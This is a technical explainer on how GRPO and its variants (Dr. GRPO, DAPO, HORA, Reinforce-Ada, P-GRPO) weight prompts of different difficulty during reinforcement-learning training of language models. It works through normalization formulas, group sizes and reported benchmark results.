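Each answer's gradient is the direction in parameter space that raises that answer's probability fastest. The multiplier σ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. GRPO divides by this same number, which reduces the multiplier from σ² to σ. The value of σ is 0.33 for a group with one correct answer out of eight, 0.5 for a group with four, and 0 if all eight are right or all eight are wrong.

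*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) proposed a variant, Dr. GRPO, which skips the division and keeps the multiplier σ². The evenly split group then has 2.3 times the multiplier of the group with one correct answer, compared with 1.5 times under GRPO. So equal group sizes don't give prompts equal weight under either method.

### Does GRPO favour extreme prompts or moderate ones?

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* objects that dividing by the standard deviation gives too much weight to questions that are very easy or very hard. This seems to contradict Bay and Yearick, who stress that evenly split groups, which come from moderately difficult questions, produce the largest updates.

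Both are right, because they measure weight against different things. If p is the model's success rate on a prompt, the multiplier approaches √(p(1−p)) for GRPO and p(1−p) for Dr. GRPO as groups get larger.

| Method | Average multiplier at p = 0.05 | Average multiplier at p = 0.5 | Moderate prompt's weight (hard prompt: 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, very large groups | 0.22 | 0.50 | 2.3 |
| GRPO, groups of 8 | 0.12 | 0.46 | 3.9 |
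| Dr. GRPO, very large groups | 0.048 | 0.25 | 5.3 |
| Dr. GRPO, groups of 8 | 0.042 | 0.22 | 5.3 |

Dr. GRPO optimizes the average success rate across prompts, so a one-point improvement counts equally on every prompt. GRPO multiplies the weight of that improvement by 1/√(p(1−p)), which is 4.6 for the hard prompt and 2 for the moderate one. Relative to the success rate, GRPO therefore over-weights the hard prompt by a factor of 2.3. But the moderate prompt's gradient is 5.3 times the hard prompt's before this weighting, so it is still 2.3 times as large afterward. Very easy prompts behave like hard ones, since p = 0.95 gives the same numbers as p = 0.05.

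These figures are calculated as if the contrast between correct and wrong answers were equally large on both prompts. In a language model the contrast will differ, so the figures describe how the method weights prompts rather than exactly how far each prompt moves the parameters.

Bay and Yearick calculated how the division would affect training on 215,608 mathematics problems that a Llama model had tried 64 times each. With very large groups, prompts with success rates below 10% or above 90% would contribute 13.9% of the total gradient under Dr. GRPO and 24.7% under GRPO. The gradient share from prompts with success rates between 40% and 60% would fall from 22.8% to 17.5%. In a simulated training run with groups of eight, the share from the extreme prompts rose much less, from 14.3% to 17.0%.

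The shift is smaller because a group of eight often contains no successes when successes are rare. For a hard prompt with a success rate of p = 0.05, the average GRPO multiplier for groups of eight is only 54% of its large-group value, compared with 93% for a moderate prompt with p = 0.5. Reaching 95% takes 69 responses on the hard prompt and 11 on the moderate one. Raising the group size for every prompt therefore also moves weight toward the hardest and easiest prompts.

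### When every response gets the same score

If all the responses in a group have the same score, every advantage is zero and the prompt has no effect on that step. With eight responses, this happens 66% of the time when the model has a 5% chance of success on each response, and less than 1% of the time when it has a 50% chance. In Bay and Yearick's problem collection, 44% of prompts would have no effect with groups of eight, and 17% with groups of 64. They call the 11% of problems that the model always or never solved in 64 tries "irreducible", though with a few hundred tries the model would probably have both successes and failures on some of them.

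A method called DAPO discards unanimous groups and generates others to fill the batch. Unanimous groups already have zero weight under GRPO, so discarding them matters only because of what replaces them. *Reinforce-Ada* (Xiong, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes DAPO as moving on to new prompts and argues that this biases training toward questions of medium difficulty. GRPO has the same bias without discarding anything. Replacing unanimous groups with groups from other prompts makes the updates larger overall but doesn't change the prompts' relative weights.

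The weights change if the program keeps drawing new responses to the same prompt until it gets a mixed group. The hard prompt's average multiplier then rises from 0.12 to 0.35, while the moderate prompt's stays at about 0.47, so the hard prompt goes from about a quarter of the moderate one's weight to about three quarters. The program has to generate about 24 responses to the hard prompt for each usable group.

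In *Where Groups Split*, Ellison, Ruiz and colleagues (2026) tested the redrawing version with a cap on the number of redraws. On mathematics, a 1.7-billion-parameter model reached 38.5% average accuracy, compared with 37.7% for ordinary GRPO. Their own method, Aperture, changes how often each prompt is drawn, which also weights the prompts, since drawing one twice as often doubles its weight. It briefly trains a copy of the model on 512 prompts, finds prompts in the whole pool that the copy went from almost always getting wrong to sometimes getting right, and draws those more often in the main run. Accuracy rose to 39.5%, or 40.1% with redrawing as well, and the share of mixed groups rose from 45.8% to 60.7% with Aperture alone. The preparation increased the number of responses generated by 14.7%.

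### Are the advantages themselves biased?

*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that small groups also distort the advantages. The analysis covers only mixed groups, since the others have no effect. At a true success rate of 5%, mixed groups of eight have an average success rate of 15%, because the all-wrong groups have dropped out. A correct answer to such a prompt gets +0.83 on average, before any division by the standard deviation. It would get +0.95 if the program could subtract the true success rate instead of the group's average. Similarly, wrong answers to very easy prompts get too small a penalty. The distortion shrinks as groups get larger.

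The shortfall is less worrying than it looks. The program subtracts the group's mean score from each response's score, and that mean includes the response's own score. With eight responses per group, and including unanimous groups, this shrinks the average advantage by one eighth at every success rate. Reducing 0.95 by one eighth gives 0.83. Bay and Yearick point out that the learning rate can absorb a constant factor like this. Yang and colleagues themselves say that the bias disappears from the group mean when unanimous groups are included.

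The proposed remedy tracks the model's recent accuracy and gives more weight to prompts that are hard by that standard. It improved GRPO and several variants on five mathematics tests. The gain may come from putting more weight on hard prompts, which could help whether or not the original advantages were biased.

### Near-ties under a reward model

Most of this analysis assumes pass-or-fail scores. A reward model trained on human preferences gives scores on a continuous scale, so exact ties are rare and nearly every group has some effect. But dividing by the standard deviation can then give nearly identical responses full-sized advantages because of differences that nobody cares about. If four responses score 0.50 and four score 0.51, their advantages are −1 and +1, exactly as if the scores had been 0 and 1. Under Dr. GRPO they would be −0.005 and +0.005.

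*EFRame* (2025) describes a version of this that occurs when the score combines correctness with something minor, such as length. If all the answers in a group are correct, or all are wrong, length alone decides the advantages. Training may then reward a wrong answer for being short. *EFRame* therefore uses pass-or-fail scores wherever possible.

### Giving some prompts more responses

Since groups of eight waste so many hard prompts, several recent methods vary the group size. If one prompt has 32 responses and another has 8, averaging the loss over all 40 gives the first prompt four times the weight of the second. Averaging within each prompt first removes that factor of four, as it does for preference pairs.

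Per-prompt averaging removes only part of the effect of group size under GRPO. At a success rate of p = 0.05, going from 8 to 32 responses raises the average multiplier from 0.12 to 0.19, because fewer groups have responses that all succeed or all fail. The prompt's weight therefore grows by a factor of 1.6 with per-prompt averaging and 6.4 without it. At p = 0.5, GRPO's multiplier barely changes. Dr. GRPO's multiplier grows by only 11% for the same increase in group size, whatever the success rate.

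*Where to Spend Rollouts* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses per-prompt averaging with the stated aim of giving each prompt equal weight, however many responses it receives. Its method, HORA, first generates eight responses per prompt. It then allocates the remaining budget one response at a time, each to the prompt where it is most likely to be the first correct extra response. If all eight initial responses were wrong, the estimated chance is 10% for the first extra response, 8.2% for the second and 6.8% for the third. If all eight were right, the chances are 90%, 8.2% and 1.4%, so an easy prompt gets one or two extra responses and then stops receiving them.

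In a run with a 7-billion-parameter model, the prompts with no correct early answers made up 15% of the total and received 58% of the extra responses. Each got an average of 104 extra responses, of which 3.6 were correct. Under a plain average over responses, a prompt with 112 responses would have 14 times the weight of one with eight.

HORA used the same total number of responses as ordinary GRPO with groups of 32. On the 30-problem AIME 2025 competition, the 7-billion-parameter model solved 73.3% of problems at least once in 1,024 tries, up from 66.7%, a gain of two problems. Its single-try accuracy rose by three to four points on two easier tests, but for smaller models single-try accuracy was about the same as GRPO's. The comparison doesn't include a version of HORA that averages over responses, so it can't show how much the equal weighting contributed.

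*Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) also averages within each prompt. It sorts prompts into bins by difficulty and chooses a group size for each bin while keeping the average number of responses per prompt fixed.

Other methods differ mainly in how they allocate responses among prompts. *Knapsack RL* (2025) assigns each combination of a task and a number of responses a value and the compute it needs, then picks the most valuable set that fits the budget, which favours harder tasks. *Dataset Mismatch Matters in Group Relative Policy Optimization for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives fewer responses to prompts whose groups are repeatedly unanimous. These methods share much the same motivation, which *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) illustrates with two questions that get eight responses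 each. The hard one produces no correct answer, and the easy one uses more responses than it needs.

### Using the number of responses as a weight

Xiong and colleagues designed Reinforce-Ada to give hard prompts more weight, the opposite of HORA's aim. Its objective is the average logarithm of the success rate instead of the success rate itself. This multiplies each prompt's gradient by 1/p, which is 20 at p = 0.05 and 2 at p = 0.5. With large groups, the multipliers from the earlier table become 0.95 for the hard prompt and 0.50 for the moderate one, so the hard prompt has more weight even in absolute terms.

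One version estimates each prompt's success rate, p, from earlier training and generates responses in proportion to 1/√p. It then multiplies the advantages by another 1/√p, giving a combined weight of 1/p. This works only if the program averages over all responses. Averaging within each prompt first would remove the 1/√p factor that comes from the response counts.

Another version generates responses until it has enough correct and wrong ones, up to a maximum of 32 in the experiments, then keeps four, split evenly if possible. Every prompt has the same group size again, so the extra responses no longer add weight. Xiong and colleagues say they restore that weight by multiplying the gradient by 1/p, but their printed algorithm omits this factor, so it isn't clear which form produced their results. The even split also changes the weights by itself. At a 5% success rate, correct answers make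 up half of the responses used for training instead of one in 20.

On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, this even-split version averaged 47.6% on mathematics tests, but each step took 2.8 times as long as ordinary GRPO with groups of four. GRPO scored 45.3% with groups of four and 47.3% with groups of 16, and DAPO scored 45.9%. The version that estimates success rates in advance scored 46.5%, compared with 46.1% for GRPO with groups of eight, which used about the same number of responses. Weighting hard prompts more heavily seems to help slightly, but these methods also change the information in each group, and the results don't show how much each change contributed.

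*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025), a much larger study, compared ways of averaging on an 8-billion-parameter model. Averaging within each prompt led to a higher projected final score than averaging over responses or over tokens (the word pieces that a model reads and writes). Every prompt had 16 responses, so averaging over responses also gave prompts equal weight. Those two options differed only in how they treated long and short responses to the same prompt, so comparing them doesn't show whether weighting prompts equally helps.

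### Normalizing by a preference group's history

When users want different things, the scale of the rewards can vary from one kind of user to another. Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, developed a version of GRPO at Apple for this case, called P-GRPO. It sorts users into clusters with similar preferences and keeps a running mean and standard deviation of all the rewards that each cluster has produced. A response's advantage is then

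(reward − cluster's past mean) / cluster's past standard deviation.

Suppose a cluster's rewards have averaged 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and all eight responses to a new prompt score 0.4. GRPO would give each response an advantage of zero, while P-GRPO gives each +1 and raises the probability of all eight. The effect of this shared advantage averages out over many draws, because subtracting a number that doesn't depend on the response leaves the expected gradient unchanged, but it can make individual updates noisier.

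Dividing by a cluster-wide number also changes the weights, because it puts clusters with narrow and wide ranges of reward on the same scale. Within a cluster, prompts whose responses differ more in reward have more weight, as under Dr. GRPO. The formula doesn't adjust for the number of prompts in each cluster, so a cluster with ten times as many prompts still gets about ten times as many updates.

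The main test used MovieLens, a collection of film ratings. An 8-billion-parameter model received a user's profile and history and had to pick the film the user watched next.

| Method | Accuracy | Gap between best- and worst-served clusters |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 71.9% | 12.5 points |
| GRPO, normalized by cluster within each batch | 73.7% | 11.2 points |
| Variational preference learning | 75.3% | 23.2 points |
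| P-GRPO | 75.7% | 11.3 points |

Only P-GRPO's improvement over GRPO was statistically significant. In another comparison, with four films to choose from, P-GRPO led by about two points (65.8% to 63.8%) rather than nearly four. Normalizing by cluster within each batch closed the gap between clusters just as well but was less accurate, probably because a batch contains too few users from the rare clusters to estimate their spread.

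P-GRPO's advantage over GRPO disappeared when the team assigned users to ten clusters at random, so the clusters have to be meaningful. Putting everyone in a single cluster also did worse than using ten real ones. An AI judge preferred P-GRPO's book reviews and music descriptions to GRPO's in every cluster. It's less clear why GRPO should neglect minorities, since all the responses in a group are for the same user and GRPO never compares one user's rewards with another's.

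### How much does the choice of normalization matter?

In Bay and Yearick's simulated run, GRPO had raised the average success rate on the hardest quarter of prompts to 99% after 150 steps, while Dr. GRPO had raised it to 88%. But each of the 6,000 simulated prompts had its own parameter, so the weights could change only how quickly the model learned each one. Some of the gap may come from Dr. GRPO training more slowly overall, because its multiplier is never more than half of GRPO's for the same group.

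Real language models have shown smaller differences. Khatri and colleagues found similar performance whether they divided by the prompt's standard deviation, by the whole batch's, or not at all. In the original experiments on Dr. GRPO, its main benefit was shorter wrong answers. This probably has more to do with its other change, which is to stop dividing each response's loss by its length. Under GRPO, that division makes the penalty per token smaller for long wrong answers than for short ones.

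*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (Hou, 2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model on school mathematics for 80 steps, with groups of eight responses. Four variants of GRPO, which changed the normalization or dropped the group mean, averaged between 49.7% and 53.7%, and Dr. GRPO was the highest. Hou attributes the differences to chance. That may be right, but the four-point range is more than twice the largest gap between two runs of the same variant (1.8 points), and two runs per variant are too few to tell.

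The prompt's wording had a far larger effect in Hou's experiments. Without worked examples, the untrained model answered 0.08% of questions correctly, so more than 99% of groups would have contained only wrong answers. With three worked examples in the prompt, it answered 18.3% correctly, and about 80% of groups would be expected to mix right and wrong answers.
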